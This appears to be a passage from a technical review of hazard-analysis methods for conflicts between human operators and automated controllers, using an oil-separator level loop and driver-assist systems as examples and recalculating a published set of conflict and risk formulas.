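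| The level is falling, but the transmitter exaggerates the fall | Controller keeps opening the valve; operator holds it back | Command too strong or too long | Overflow | Limit on valve opening; transmitter reset |
| The operator expects a slug of liquid | Operator closes the valve; controller opens it | Opposed actions without a fault | Overflow when the slug arrives | Set level that the operator can lower |
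| Both parties register a low level | Both open the valve | Doubled correction | Level overshoots, leaving less room for a surge | Display of the controller's current command |
| A technician leaves the controller in manual | Neither closes the valve as the level rises | Inaction by both | Overflow | Clear mode display; independent high-level trip |
| The operator restores automatic control too early | Controller repeats the action that the operator has just undone | Commands in the wrong order | Overflow, or gas in the oil outlet | Comparison of both readings before handing back |
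| An intruder raises the set level to 0.80 m | Controller opens the valve; operator closes it | Opposed actions | Overflow at the next surge | Fixed limits on the set level |
| A screen has replaced the gauge, and the transmitter reads low | Both want the valve open | Agreed error | Overflow | Independent gauge or high-level switch |

The agreed error is not a conflict, but leaving it out would favour the screen, which removes several of the other rows.

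The exaggerated fall comes from an episode in Wen's simulation. The transmitter's reading begins to drop at 1,200 seconds and sets off an alarm at 1,300. The operator's reading also falls but stays higher than the transmitter's. The controller opens the valve, and the operator tries to stop it from opening too far. At 1,600 seconds the operator finds that the transmitter is wrong and resets it, and the level is back to normal 100 seconds later. Both readings showed the level falling, and the conflict was over how far to open the valve, so a guide question limited to opposite intentions might have missed it.

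A row is complete only when the analyst can trace the events all the way to the loss. In Wen's worst episode, the valve breaks 440 seconds after the alarm and sticks fully open, and the tank overflows 20 seconds later. A safeguard that prompts the operator to cut out the controller would have had more than seven minutes to work, while one triggered by the valve's failure would have had 20 seconds (own calculation).

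Wen also lists interventions that operators can use, such as restoring power, correcting the wiring, recalibrating or replacing a component, and flushing out impurities. These are useful entries for the last column, but nearly all of them are repairs. In the dispute over the slug, nothing needs repair, and the operator needs a way to tell the controller that the goal has changed. The analyst should also check what each safeguard depends on. An alarm driven by the drifting transmitter uses the same faulty reading as the controller, so it will appear to confirm the controller's decision.

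### Sharing a steering wheel

Monkhouse's shared-control hazard analysis adds a systematic way to find which commands the two parties share. The analyst needs a description of what the vehicle feature does and a list of driving skills, such as keeping in lane or avoiding obstacles. For each skill, the analyst notes who carries it out, who monitors it and who is responsible for keeping the vehicle safe.

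Monkhouse's main example is a highway assist system available on Alfa Romeo cars. It controls speed, following distance and lane position on the motorway while the driver keeps a light hold on the wheel. The driver remains responsible for safety and does most of the work of avoiding obstacles and noticing that a lane is about to end. The driver's and the system's skills lead to the same two commands, steering and changing speed, so the analysis concentrates on these. Monkhouse finds 18 unsafe control actions, and in four of them the driver and the automation are steering at the same time (own count).

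She then works out how each could come about. Besides the usual STPA questions about faulty feedback and control, her list asks what the driver believes about the automation and how much time there is to react. It turns up all three joint cases:

- An object falls from the vehicle in front. The driver steers round it while the lane-centring function pulls the car back.
- The driver and the automation both apply a steering correction, and the car responds too strongly.
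- The driver sees an object far ahead and feels the wheel move. The driver assumes that the car is already avoiding the object, but it is only centring itself in the lane.

The questions also uncover a clash that the joint cases don't describe well. The driver nudges the wheel by accident, the system treats this as a deliberate override and switches itself off, and the car can leave its lane. Monkhouse proposes specifying how hard and how long the driver must steer before the system cancels, and keeping the system's current state obvious at all times. These requirements need testing together because a higher threshold prevents accidental cancellations but also makes the system harder to override when an object is in the way.

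Monkhouse tried the method herself on features with different levels of automation, and worked with engineers from the autonomous-vehicle company Oxbotica on a highly automated feature. She calls the result a proof of concept and says practitioners still need to test it in product development. Case studies like these show that the questions identify plausible clashes, but they don't show how many real clashes the questions would miss.

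The division into doing, monitoring and keeping safe also works well for a plant. On the separator, the controller regulates the level and the operator monitors it. If nobody has written down who must prevent an overflow, the analyst has found a likely reason for both to fail to act.

### Tasks that depend on each other

*Concurrent task analysis* starts instead with what everyone must do for the operation to succeed. Cosmin-Spanoche, Correa-Jullian and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deriving human-system safety metrics for heavy-duty automated vehicle applications* that it models each agent as taking in information, making a decision and acting. The analyst breaks each party's work into tasks of this kind, looks at how the tasks interact, and works out which are critical and how an error in one could spread to others.

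Ramos and colleagues first applied this approach to autonomous ships with remote operators, according to Cosmin-Spanoche's *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (2024). She studies automated trucks, which may involve up to four parties: the driving system, a safety driver, a fleet operations centre and sometimes a safety operator on board, so a two-column table of data and goals would no longer be enough.

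Concurrent task analysis needs more preparation than a control drawing. Cosmin-Spanoche first defines a reference fleet, its phases of operation and the division of work. She then draws *event sequence diagrams*, which show how a scenario can branch, for example when a truck approaches the limits of the conditions in which it can drive itself. The task analysis sets out what each party must do during the scenario. She uses it to derive measures of handovers, alerts and trust.

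For the separator, the analyst might consider the false high-level alarm. The operator has to read the gauge, decide that the transmitter is wrong and flush it. Meanwhile, the controller must not move the valve far. The operator can't judge how urgent the job is without knowing what the controller is doing, so a screen that doesn't show the valve position lacks information the operator needs (own example).

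The method starts from the tasks needed for success, so it is probably weaker at finding unintended actions. An accidental nudge of the steering wheel, for example, is not a planned task, and an analyst is more likely to find it by asking an STPA question about unwanted commands.

### Handover, message by message

The order and timing of messages matter a great deal when control passes between the human and the AI. *Human interaction safety analysis (HISA)*, a method description from the European research project VALU3S, sets out four steps for analysing them. The method has so far focused on the handover of driving.

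The designer begins with a proposed protocol, an agreed exchange of signals for passing control. The analyst then draws the sequence of messages between the person and the machine, with different combinations of time intervals. Next, the analyst traces what follows if an event in the sequence fails, and builds a fault tree for each failure, covering human behaviour as well as electronics. The analyst then assesses the risk, and the designer changes the interface if too much risk remains.

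A short protocol for the separator could have four steps: the operator presses "manual", the controller releases the valve, a lamp confirms the release, and the operator moves the valve. If the operator moves the valve before the controller has released it, the operator and controller are both driving it. If the lamp comes on late, the operator may press the button again and hand control straight back to the controller (own example). A control drawing with an arrow marked "manual switch" wouldn't reveal either problem.

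The method needs realistic response times. For driving, Bloomfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a driver to take over comfortably. An analyst should also try slower responses, since a driver who is startled or has been watching a film may need longer than an alert one.

According to VALU3S, the method is immature, has no dedicated software and has not been applied to real use cases. For now, it is useful as a careful way to examine a handover design on paper.

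### Choosing a method

*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* offers some evidence on how hazard methods compare in practice. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tried four methods in three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the industry. The workshops covered autonomous haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and remotely controlled processing plants.

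The two traditional methods were a general hazard identification meeting (HAZID) and failure mode and effects analysis with a ranking of how critical each failure is. The others were STPA and *Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience* (SAfER), which examines the ways people might respond to a situation. Participants found HAZID easy to use and the most useful for identifying threats. They rated SAfER highest overall, and best for judging the size of impacts and suggesting what to do next. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no method was effective alone across the three cases.

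The ratings call for some caution. Each method was scheduled for 75 minutes, with STPA last, in the afternoon, which probably put an unfamiliar and detailed technique at a disadvantage. The scenarios were also hypothetical and generalised, so nobody could compare the lists with what later went wrong at a real mine.

SAfER does suggest questions that the other methods leave out. Its worksheet prompts analysts to consider how people might avoid a task, react automatically, guess, copy what worked before, follow cues, follow the procedure or reason the problem out. For example, a separator operator who once fixed a false reading by flushing sand out of the transmitter may well flush it again when it needs a reset. Analysts then use the worksheet to consider whether the design should promote, prevent or tolerate that response.

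Hassall and colleagues propose a hybrid method that starts with an STPA diagram of how people and systems interact. They suggest following this with a HAZID meeting if the system already exists, or with a failure analysis based on the commands in the diagram if it is new. In both cases, analysts then use a refined version of SAfER to examine what people might do.

This also seems a sensible base for analysing conflict, with the three joint questions added for every actuator that both parties can move. Monkhouse's division of responsibility is worth the extra work when a human and an AI share a control continuously. Concurrent task analysis suits operations with several parties, especially remote ones. Human interaction safety analysis suits systems where the handover itself is the danger. For a single valve with two controllers, the drawing and the guide questions are probably enough.

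### Signs that the list is incomplete

No method can prove that an analyst has found every clash, but some gaps are easy to detect. On the separator, the operator and the controller can each open the valve, close it or leave it alone, and the level can be low, normal or high. Each of these 27 combinations (own count) should have an entry, even if it is only "harmless", because a blank means that nobody has considered the case. If every row traces the clash to a faulty sensor, the analyst has probably overlooked clashes that occur when both parties are working properly.

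Such checks cover only what is in the drawing. If the analyst had drawn only instruments and wires, they would miss the telephone call about the slug. Monkhouse writes that going through all her questions can give confidence that the analyst has explored the full range of scenario types. This is reasonable, but one type can contain many scenarios that nobody thought of.

Two teams that search for clashes separately can roughly estimate how many they have both missed. For example, if team A finds 20 clashes and team B finds 15, with 10 on both lists, team B has found half of team A's clashes. If team B has also found half of all clashes, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing (own calculation). The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious clashes and miss the obscure ones.

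Operating experience has a similar bias. Bloomfield and colleagues consider test vehicles in which safety drivers intervene when something goes wrong and engineers then correct the behaviour. Drivers report the problems that are easiest to notice, so over time the remaining problems tend to be those they are least able to detect and handle. Drivers may also become less vigilant as interventions become rare. Fewer interventions can therefore mean that the system is safer, that drivers are missing more, or both.

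Any surprise that isn't in the table is evidence of a gap, even if it did no harm. The analyst should add it and look for similar cases elsewhere in the plant. The table can also go out of date without any surprise. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that drivers adapt to automation, so a vehicle's model of their behaviour may become inaccurate. On the separator, a new grade of crude, a software update or a screen in place of the sight gauge would each justify going through the questions again.

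## Measuring how far human and AI differ

A hazard table shows where an operator and a controller could conflict, but not how far apart they are at a given moment or whether the gap is growing. Wen measures this gap with three quantities, one for each kind of conflict: the *observation difference*, the *interpretation difference* and the *action difference* (VOD, VID and VAD in the process-safety papers). Readings and actions can simply be subtracted, but interpretations are harder to compare because a conclusion is not a number.

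### Differences in readings and valve positions

The observation difference is the controller's reading minus the operator's reading of the same quantity at the same moment:

d_x = x_C − x_H

If the separator's transmitter gives 0.54 m and the operator reads 0.50 m from the sight gauge, the difference is +0.04 m. The action difference compares the valve openings that the two parties want:

d_u = u_C − u_H

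If the controller sets the valve to 45 per cent while the operator wants 55 per cent, the difference is −10 percentage points.

Small differences are normal, so each measure needs limits. For readings, the limits are ±0.01 m, which is one standard deviation (σ) of the oil level. Wen derives them by assuming the operator's reading equals the controller's on average, so that the difference averages zero and has the same σ as the level.

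The limits for actions follow from the limits for readings. Suppose each party responds to a reading x by setting the valve to g(x). Near the set level x₀, g is almost a straight line with slope g′(x₀), so a typical difference of σ between the readings produces a typical difference of |g′(x₀)|σ between the valve openings. For illustration, if both parties moved the valve by two percentage points for each centimetre of oil, the limits for actions would be ±2 percentage points.

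In this derivation, both parties use the same rule g, so they could never differ over the valve when they have the same reading. But they do differ when the operator makes room for a slug of liquid. The simulation doesn't meet the assumption either, since its controller and simulated operator use different formulas. It seems safer to record the two commands directly and measure how much they differ during quiet operation.

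Wen also concludes that the tank's transfer function turns a difference in actions into a difference in observations. But a real separator has one tank and one level, so a disagreement over the valve does not by itself make the gauge and transmitter readings differ. The conclusion would hold for two identical tanks, one run by the controller and the other by the operator. With the published transfer function, a steady difference of one percentage point in valve opening would put their levels more than 1 cm apart in under three seconds (own calculation).

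### Growing and shrinking differences

The slope of the difference over time shows whether a conflict is getting worse. Outside the limits, the rule is:

| | Difference is rising | Difference is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Above the upper limit | Diverging | Converging |
| Below the lower limit | Converging | Diverging |

The rule accounts for two directions because the difference can be positive or negative. A difference that goes from −0.04 to −0.02 m is rising, but the gap between the two readings is shrinking. A slope of zero can mean that the gap is steady or has reached a turning point. Wen counts a conflict as being resolved when the slope passes through zero and the gap starts to shrink.

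Raw readings fluctuate too much to give a reliable slope, so the method smooths them with a moving average and then fits straight lines to successive stretches. In the first episode of the simulation, the fitted slope between 500 and 800 seconds is 0.00051 m per second, or about 3 cm a minute.

The slope can also indicate how much time is left before the difference becomes dangerous. In the third episode the difference is 0.05 m at 2,080 seconds and has been growing by about 0.6 mm a second. If the plant considered 0.15 m dangerous, the operator would have a little under three minutes (own calculation, illustrative limit). The estimate assumes that the difference keeps growing at the same rate, which would not be the case in a sudden fault.

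### The 3,000-second simulation

Wen runs the separator for 3,000 seconds with three episodes, each beginning with a transmitter that drifts:

| | First episode | Second episode | Third episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift begins | 500 s, upwards | 1,200 s, downwards | 2,000 s, upwards |
| Alarm | 600 s | 1,300 s | 2,060 s |
| Observation difference | Diverges until 800 s, then converges | Diverges until 1,600 s, then converges | Diverges until 2,500 s |
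| Action conflict | None | Over how far to open the valve | Controller closes the valve, operator opens it |
| Turning point | Operator flushes the transmitter at 800 s | Operator resets the transmitter at 1,600 s | None |
| Outcome | Normal at 900 s | Normal at 1,700 s | Valve fails at 2,500 s; tank overflows at 2,520 s |

In the third episode, the observation difference is 0.02 m at 2,030 seconds, 30 seconds before the alarm, and 0.30 m by 2,500 seconds. The transmitter then reads 0.72 m, so the operator's reading is 0.42 m (own calculation). The higher reading indicates that the tank is much too full and the lower that it is too empty, so each party has a sensible reason for how it is operating the valve.

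The measures track all of this correctly, but Wen scripted the events in advance. The drifts are ramp signals added to the transmitter's reading, and the three episodes follow three scenarios from the method's own flowchart. By 800 seconds in the first episode, the fitted slope implies a reading about 15 cm too high (own calculation). A PID controller would close the valve in response, but in the scenario it leaves the valve alone. The valve failure must also be scripted, because the published equations don't include any way for opposing commands to wear out a valve.

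The run shows how to calculate the differences and follow their trends, but it does not show that conflict causes accidents or how often a dispute like this would break a valve.

The published table reverses the sign of the action difference in the second and third episodes. In the second, the controller opens the valve further than the operator wants, so the difference should be positive. In the third, the controller closes it, so the difference should be negative. The conclusions about diverging and converging still hold, because reversing the sign of the difference also reverses its slope.

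The other detail, which matters more in practice, is that both differences shrink to zero between 2,500 and 2,520 seconds, while the tank is filling towards an overflow. Wen notes that this convergence is meaningless, but an automatic monitor that used only the slope would report that the conflict was ending. The monitor needs a separate check on whether the tank level is safe. This check would also help when the human and AI agree but are both wrong, because the difference is then zero throughout.

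### How often the limits give false alarms

A limit of one standard deviation is very tight. About 32 per cent of values in a normal distribution lie more than one standard deviation from the average, so the method would flag that share of samples even when nothing was wrong. At one sample a second, that is over 1,100 flags an hour.

The ±1 cm limits flag more normal samples if both readings are noisy. When two independent readings each have a standard deviation of 1 cm, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 cm, or about 1.41 cm, and the limits flag about 48 per cent of normal samples.

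Wider limits reduce the false alarms, but they also delay the detection of a real drift. The last column below assumes a drift of 0.6 mm a second, as in the third episode, and ignores noise (all figures are own calculations):

| Limit | False alarms, one noisy reading | False alarms, two noisy readings | Time for the drift to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 cm | 32% | 48% | 17 s |
| ±2 cm | 4.6% | 16% | 33 s |
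| ±3 cm | 0.3% | 3.4% | 50 s |
| ±4 cm | Under 0.01% | 0.5% | 67 s |

The ordinary alarm in the third episode comes 60 seconds after the drift begins. Limits of ±4 cm would not give an earlier warning, and limits of ±3 cm would give one only ten seconds earlier.

Wen acknowledges that the one-sigma limit may be rather strict, but sees an advantage in detecting conflicts before faults appear. That did happen in the third episode. In daily use, though, an operator who gets a warning every few seconds will soon ignore them all, including the early warnings that are correct.

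Smoothing is probably better than widening the limits, and the moving average that the method already uses for the slope would work here too. Averaging the last 25 one-second samples reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 1.41 to 0.28 cm, so limits of ±1 cm flag only about 0.04 per cent of normal samples. The average lags about 12 seconds behind a steady drift, which still leaves half a minute before the alarm (own calculation). A 25-second average works only if the noise changes from one second to the next. Oil that sloshes slowly would need a longer one.

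All these rates depend on where the centimetre of variation comes from. If the oil level rises and falls by a centimetre and both instruments follow it exactly, their difference stays at zero and there are no false alarms. Wen's σ describes variation in the level, but setting the limits requires the spread of the difference between the two readings. An engineer can measure that spread by logging both readings for a few days of normal operation.

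This limit is only statistical, so a plant could set a second one based on the task, such as the smallest error in the level that would lead an operator to move the valve the wrong way. A difference would then count as an observation conflict only if it exceeded both limits.

### Comparing conclusions

Suppose the transmitter gives a high level. The controller's software and the operator each consider three explanations, and give each one a probability (illustrative figures):

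| Explanation | AI | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The level really is high | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The transmitter is faulty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| A brief disturbance is passing through | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Each column is a *probability vector*, a list of probabilities that add up to one. The simplest method compares only the most likely explanation in each column. Here those explanations differ, so there is an interpretation conflict. This is the basic version of the interpretation difference in Wen's overview. Wen writes each party's conclusion as a list with a one for the chosen explanation and zeros elsewhere, then subtracts one list from the other.

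To measure how strongly the parties disagree, Wen uses *cross-entropy*, a formula that machine-learning engineers use to compare a model's predictions with the right answers. It multiplies each of the AI's probabilities by the natural logarithm of the operator's probability for the same explanation, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

H(A, H) = −Σ p_A · ln p_H

For the table, this gives −(0.80 · ln 0.20 + 0.15 · ln 0.70 + 0.05 · ln 0.10) = 1.46. Most of it comes from the first row, where the AI is confident of something that the operator thinks unlikely.

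Cross-entropy has two drawbacks as a measure of this difference. It includes the AI's own uncertainty, so if the operator's probabilities were identical to the AI's, the result would be 0.61 instead of zero. Wen treats zero as the absence of an interpretation conflict, but two parties who agree perfectly will get zero only if they are also certain. Swapping the two parties in the formula also changes the result, from 1.46 to 1.67 (own calculations).

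### Where the maximum of 36.04 comes from

The method needs a maximum distance to convert a measured distance into a probability of conflict. Wen finds the maximum by comparing two parties who are each completely certain of different things. The published maximums are 36.04 for a vector with one entry, 18.02 for two entries, 12.01 for three, 0.36 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000.

By the formula, the maximum should be infinite. A party who is certain gives every other explanation a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Software avoids this by putting a very small number in place of the zero. A common choice is *machine epsilon*, the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the computer can store. In double precision, the usual format for scientific calculation, it is 2⁻⁵², or about 0.0000000000000002. Its logarithm gives

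−ln(2⁻⁵²) = 52 × ln 2 = 52 × 0.6931 = 36.04

which is exactly the published maximum (own calculation). It comes from the number format of the software and has nothing to do with the separator, the operator or the AI. In single precision, where machine epsilon is 2⁻²³, the same disagreement would score 15.94.

The other published values are 36.04 divided by the number of entries. Total disagreement therefore scores 18.02 if the analyst lists two possible conclusions and 0.36 if the analyst lists 100. Even the one-entry case makes little sense, because a party with only one possible conclusion must give it a probability of one.

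The same number determines the only distance that Wen works out in full. It comes from a separate 3,000-second run in which a logic error changes the controller's gain, the setting for how strongly it responds to an error in the level. At 2,001 seconds, the transmitter gives 0.36 m and the gain is 6 instead of the normal 0.2. The calculation goes through these steps:

1. Fit a triangular distribution to the possible readings and turn it into probabilities. The actual reading gets 0.0062.
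2. Do the same for the possible gains. The actual gain gets 0.010.
3. Multiply the two, which gives 0.000064, and put this in a vector of 100 entries with zeros everywhere else.
4. Make a similar vector for the operator, with a single entry of 0.00014.
5. Calculate the cross-entropy between the two vectors. The published result is 0.000023.

That result equals 0.000064 × 36.04 / 100 (own calculation). The software would give this value if the operator's vector had a zero where the controller's vector has its only entry. The two parties would then disagree completely, and the size of the distance would come from machine epsilon.

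The vectors in steps 3 and 4 also don't add up to one. Rescaling them to do so would have given a distance of 0.36, the maximum. The published distance is less than a ten-thousandth of that. It is unclear what the vectors represent, since a controller's gain is a setting and not a conclusion about the state of the tank.

Wen prefers cross-entropy to the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences, but the Manhattan distance looks better for this job. In the example with three explanations, the differences are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.05, and half their sum is 0.60. This means that one party would have to move 60 per cent of its probability to match the other. Half the sum is always zero when the parties agree and one when they are certain of different explanations, however many explanations there are.

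### An operator's unspoken view

All these formulas need a value for the human side, but operators rarely provide one. In an overview, Wen calls human decision-making a black box and proposes expressing everything the operator observes, concludes and does as a value of the process variable, but admits that this is debatable.

An operator's reading goes out of date between glances. After 2,080 seconds in the third episode, the level in the sight gauge falls by just over a centimetre a minute, so an operator who last looked five minutes ago is working with a value about 6 cm too high (own calculation). A camera pointed at the gauge would record the current level rather than the level the operator has in mind.

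What the operator expects can also differ from what the operator reads. Wen simulates cyberattacks on a stirred chemical reactor and assumes that the human's observations and actions match those of the controller when it is not under attack. In one run, an intruder changes the set concentration from 2 to 2.5 kilomoles per cubic metre, the reactor follows, and the observation difference is 0.5. A working instrument would also show the operator 2.5, so the 0.5 is the gap between the reactor's real state and the one the operator expected. This gap is useful to measure because it indicates surprise. An assessment should record it separately from reading errors, because recalibrating an instrument can correct a wrong reading, but correcting a mistaken expectation requires better information about what the automation is doing.

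### What it means when the operator does nothing

Operators spend most of their time watching, so the action difference depends heavily on how the analyst treats inaction. While the level is in its normal range, Wen counts an operator who does nothing as wanting the valve 50 per cent open, which is its position at the set level.

This can indicate a conflict where there is none. Suppose the level drops to 0.485 m, still within the normal range, and the controller opens the valve to 53 per cent. If the operator sees this, approves and does nothing, the action difference is three percentage points, which is outside the ±2 points calculated earlier. An operator who thinks the valve should be at 45 per cent but hasn't yet said so gets the same score (own example).

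Inaction may mean that the operator agrees, hasn't noticed, is waiting for more information, doesn't know what to do or has given up on the automation. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), a review of conflict between people and AI, states that operators commonly resolve a conflict by neglecting the system and relying on their own judgement. A log would show few disputes if the operator was ignoring the system.

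Matthews and colleagues quote a definition from earlier research that counts a conflict whenever the human's control input is inconsistent with the input that the machine expects. If the expected input is to acknowledge an alarm within a minute, the analyst can measure silence as a conflict. This doesn't reveal the reason for the silence, and Matthews and colleagues warn that a focus on control inputs may miss disagreements about judgement.

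### Several variables at once

Real plants have many readings, so for several variables Wen replaces the simple difference with the *Euclidean distance*, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

The choice of units distorts the distance. In the attack on the reactor, the concentration rises by 0.5 kilomoles per cubic metre, a quarter of its normal value, and the temperature falls by 6.5 kelvin from 373. The distance between the reactor's old and new states is √(0.5² + 6.5²) = 6.52, but it would have been 6.50 without any change in concentration (own calculation). A serious change in the product hardly affects the result because the unit of concentration gives small numbers.

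Dividing each difference by its normal spread puts the variables on a common scale. The analyst may also want to give more weight to the variables that matter most for safety, so that a reading that affects only product quality doesn't hide one that could lead to an overflow.

Monitoring many variables separately also increases false alarms. If an analyst monitors ten unrelated variables with one-sigma limits on each, at least one will fall outside its limits in about 98 per cent of normal samples (own calculation). Variables that move together cause fewer false alarms, but monitoring them separately counts the same disagreement several times. Wen suggests principal component analysis, which condenses related variables into a few combinations, though an operator may struggle to tell which instrument a combined score refers to.

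### Proxies for the operator's view

An analyst has to infer what an operator is thinking from outward signs, many of which modern control rooms can record. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) collected eye-tracking data, smartwatch measurements, simulator logs and questionnaires from 47 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI adviser and some without. They mainly wanted to test the adviser, but such data can also help to show when an operator and an AI disagree.

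Four proxies seem the most practical. The last column applies them to the first separator episode (own comparison):

| Proxy | What it can show | How it can mislead | In the first episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | The operator wants a different action | Misses doubts that the operator doesn't act on | None, because nobody moves the valve |
| Queries | The operator wants a reason or a second source | May only reflect curiosity or training | Possibly a look at the transmitter's history |
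| Response time | The operator may be hesitating | Also rises with workload, distraction or a hidden alarm | 200 seconds from alarm to flushing |
| Gaze | Which sources the operator has looked at | Looking is not the same as reading or believing | Probably a move from the screen to the gauge |

Overrides are the easiest sign of disagreement to count and the hardest to dispute, but they can miss disagreement. The first episode has none, even though the readings end up about 15 cm apart. Override rates also look low when operators don't check the AI's recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator overrides 5 of 100 recommendations, and gaze records show that the operator looked at the evidence for only 20, including all 5 that were overridden. The operator then disagreed with a quarter of the recommendations he or she examined, and the other 80 provide very little evidence about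 agreement.

Gaze is the most useful measure for observation conflict because it helps to supply the term missing from the formula, the operator's reading. If the eye tracker shows when the operator last looked at the sight gauge, the analyst can take the level at that moment as the reading. Abbas and colleagues compare participants who got their information from the on-screen procedures, the AI adviser or both. An analyst can use the same distinction to tell whether an operator still has a source independent of the AI.

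An analyst should compare an operator's response times with the same operator's times for similar alarms when the readings agreed, since some people are slower than others. A very short response time can also be a bad sign if the operator accepts a recommendation before having time to read it.

A model can also estimate the operator's view. Abbas and colleagues use a *hidden Markov model*, which infers a hidden state from a sequence of observations, as part of a system for predicting how a plant upset will develop. They also describe an earlier experiment with 11 participants in which researchers used eye-tracking data to build a computer model of an operator. The model's performance generally agreed with that of the human operators. Such a model could supply a reading and a preferred valve position every second, but these would be a typical operator's and would not reflect the telephone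 call that warned this operator of a slug of liquid.

Asking the operator is the only direct method. In a simulator, the trainer can stop the exercise and ask what the level is, what is causing it to change and what the operator would do next, with one question for each of the three difference measures. On a live plant, these questions would interrupt the work at the worst time, so a short review after each alarm is more realistic. However, people tend to adjust their memories once they know the outcome.

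Questions about trust can't replace a measure of how far human and AI differ, because, as Matthews and colleagues point out, the trust people report can differ from how much they use and rely on a system. To study conflict, they suggest asking people to describe a disagreement in their own words and rate what caused it, such as a technical weakness in the AI's analysis or something more like bad intent. These answers can explain why two operators with the same transmitter reading and the same advice respond differently, though they can't be subtracted from the reading.

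## Turning disagreement into a risk estimate

Wen's formulas convert the measured gap between human and AI into a probability, a severity and a risk. These scores rise as the gap grows, but they are much less informative about danger than their names suggest. Counting disagreements and recording how they end takes more work, but it gives an estimate that a plant can use.

### The formulas for differing readings

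The probability formula uses the same normal distribution as the ±1 cm limits. F(d) is the share of that distribution below a difference d. At the upper limit of one standard deviation (σ), F is 0.841. For a difference above that limit, Wen sets the probability of conflict at

P = (0.841 − F(d)) / (0.841 − F(d_max))

Here d_max is the largest difference possible, which is 1 m in a tank 1 m high. That is 100 standard deviations, so F(d_max) is practically 1 and the formula becomes

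P = (F(d) − 0.841) / 0.159

A matching formula covers negative differences, and P is zero inside the limits. The tank's height has no real effect on the result, so a 10 m tank would get the same score for the same gap.

For a gap of 2 cm, F is 0.977 and P is about 0.86, which means that 86 per cent of the normal differences above the upper limit would be smaller than 2 cm. P is therefore a percentile that measures how unusual the gap is. It can't be the probability that a conflict exists, because under Wen's definition any gap outside the limits is already a conflict. It isn't the probability of an accident either, since the formula doesn't refer to accidents or to any period of time.

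Wen then calculates the severity from the probability with a spreadsheet function, the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution, using the parameters 1 and 10. The risk is the product of the two:

S = BETA.INV(P, 1, 10)

R = P × S

The table compares Wen's results for the third separator episode with the same formulas applied to the gaps as printed (own calculation):

| Time | Gap | Published P | Published S | Published R | Recalculated P | Recalculated S | Recalculated R |
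|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,030 s | 0.02 m | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 2,060 s | 0.04 m | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2,080 s | 0.05 m | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 s | 0.30 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mismatch probably comes from rounding. Gaps of about 1.7, 3.6 and 5.3 cm round to the printed 2, 4 and 5 cm and would give results close to the published ones. But the score is sensitive to small differences in the gap. Any gap between 1.5 and 2.5 cm rounds to 2 cm, and over that range the risk rises from 0.05 to 0.27. An operator could easily misread a sight gauge by half a centimetre.

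Wen concludes from the table that conflict can cause severe consequences so quickly that the operator doesn't have enough time to respond. The score jumps from 0.50 to 0.77 in 20 seconds, but the speed of that jump comes from the formula. In the simulation, the operator has seven minutes to respond between the score reaching 0.77 and the valve breaking.

### Severity without consequences

The severity formula is simpler than the spreadsheet function makes it look. For the parameters 1 and 10, the cumulative beta distribution is 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰. Setting this equal to P and solving for x gives

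S = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10)

Severity is therefore just the probability on a different scale. It does not include spills, injuries, damage or cost. A 4 cm gap gets the same severity whether the tank holds water or crude oil, and whether the level is near the middle or just below the top.

The tenth root also makes the severity depend on decimals of the probability that a table would normally drop. A probability of 0.99 gives a severity of 0.37, while 0.999 gives 0.50 and 0.9999 gives 0.60 (own calculation). The published probability of 0.99 must have had further decimals, because the severity listed beside it is 0.50.

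Wen's simulation shows that the formulas can fail to distinguish a harmless gap from a dangerous one. In the first episode, sand in the transmitter produces a gap of about 15 cm but does no damage. The formulas give this gap a risk of 1.00, the same as the 30 cm gap when the valve breaks in the third episode (own calculation).

Better instruments can raise the risk score. With σ at 1 cm, a 2 cm gap has a risk of 0.15. If an engineer steadies the readings until σ is 0.5 cm, the same gap is four standard deviations wide and its risk rises to 0.57. If the readings become noisier and σ reaches 2 cm, the gap only just reaches the limit and the risk is zero (own calculation). This makes sense for a test of whether something unusual is happening, because a 2 cm gap is more surprising between two steady instruments. But the score changes in the wrong direction for a measure of risk, since a plant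 could lower it by letting its instruments deteriorate.

The overview paper uses different formulas. Wen gives severity as e^d − 1, where d is the distance between human and AI, so the severity depends on the unit of distance. A gap of 0.05 m has a severity of 0.05, but the same gap written as 5 cm has a severity of 147 (own calculation). The paper's probability formula has P on both sides and leaves out the distance, so it can't convert a gap into a probability. This looks like a misprint, because the thesis has the distance divided by its maximum in the same place.

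### How a tiny distance became a probability of 0.62

For interpretation conflict, Wen divides the distance between the two parties' conclusions by the largest possible distance, and puts the ratio into the inverse beta function with parameters α and β. In the one case worked out in full, at 2,001 seconds, the distance is 0.000023 and the maximum is 0.36. The ratio is about 0.00006, so by this measure the parties agree almost completely, but Wen still gets a conflict probability of 0.62.

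This happens because Wen sets α to 20 and β to 1. With β at 1, the function reduces to a root:

P = (d / d_max)^(1/α)

The twentieth root of 0.00006 is 0.62. Wen introduces the value of 20 with the word "suppose" and doesn't derive it from data. Other values give completely different answers (own calculation):

| α | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 2.46 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
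| 1 | 0.00006 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

Wen counts a risk below 0.5 as acceptable and anything higher as alarming. The same moment is therefore alarming when α is 20 and negligible when α is 5.

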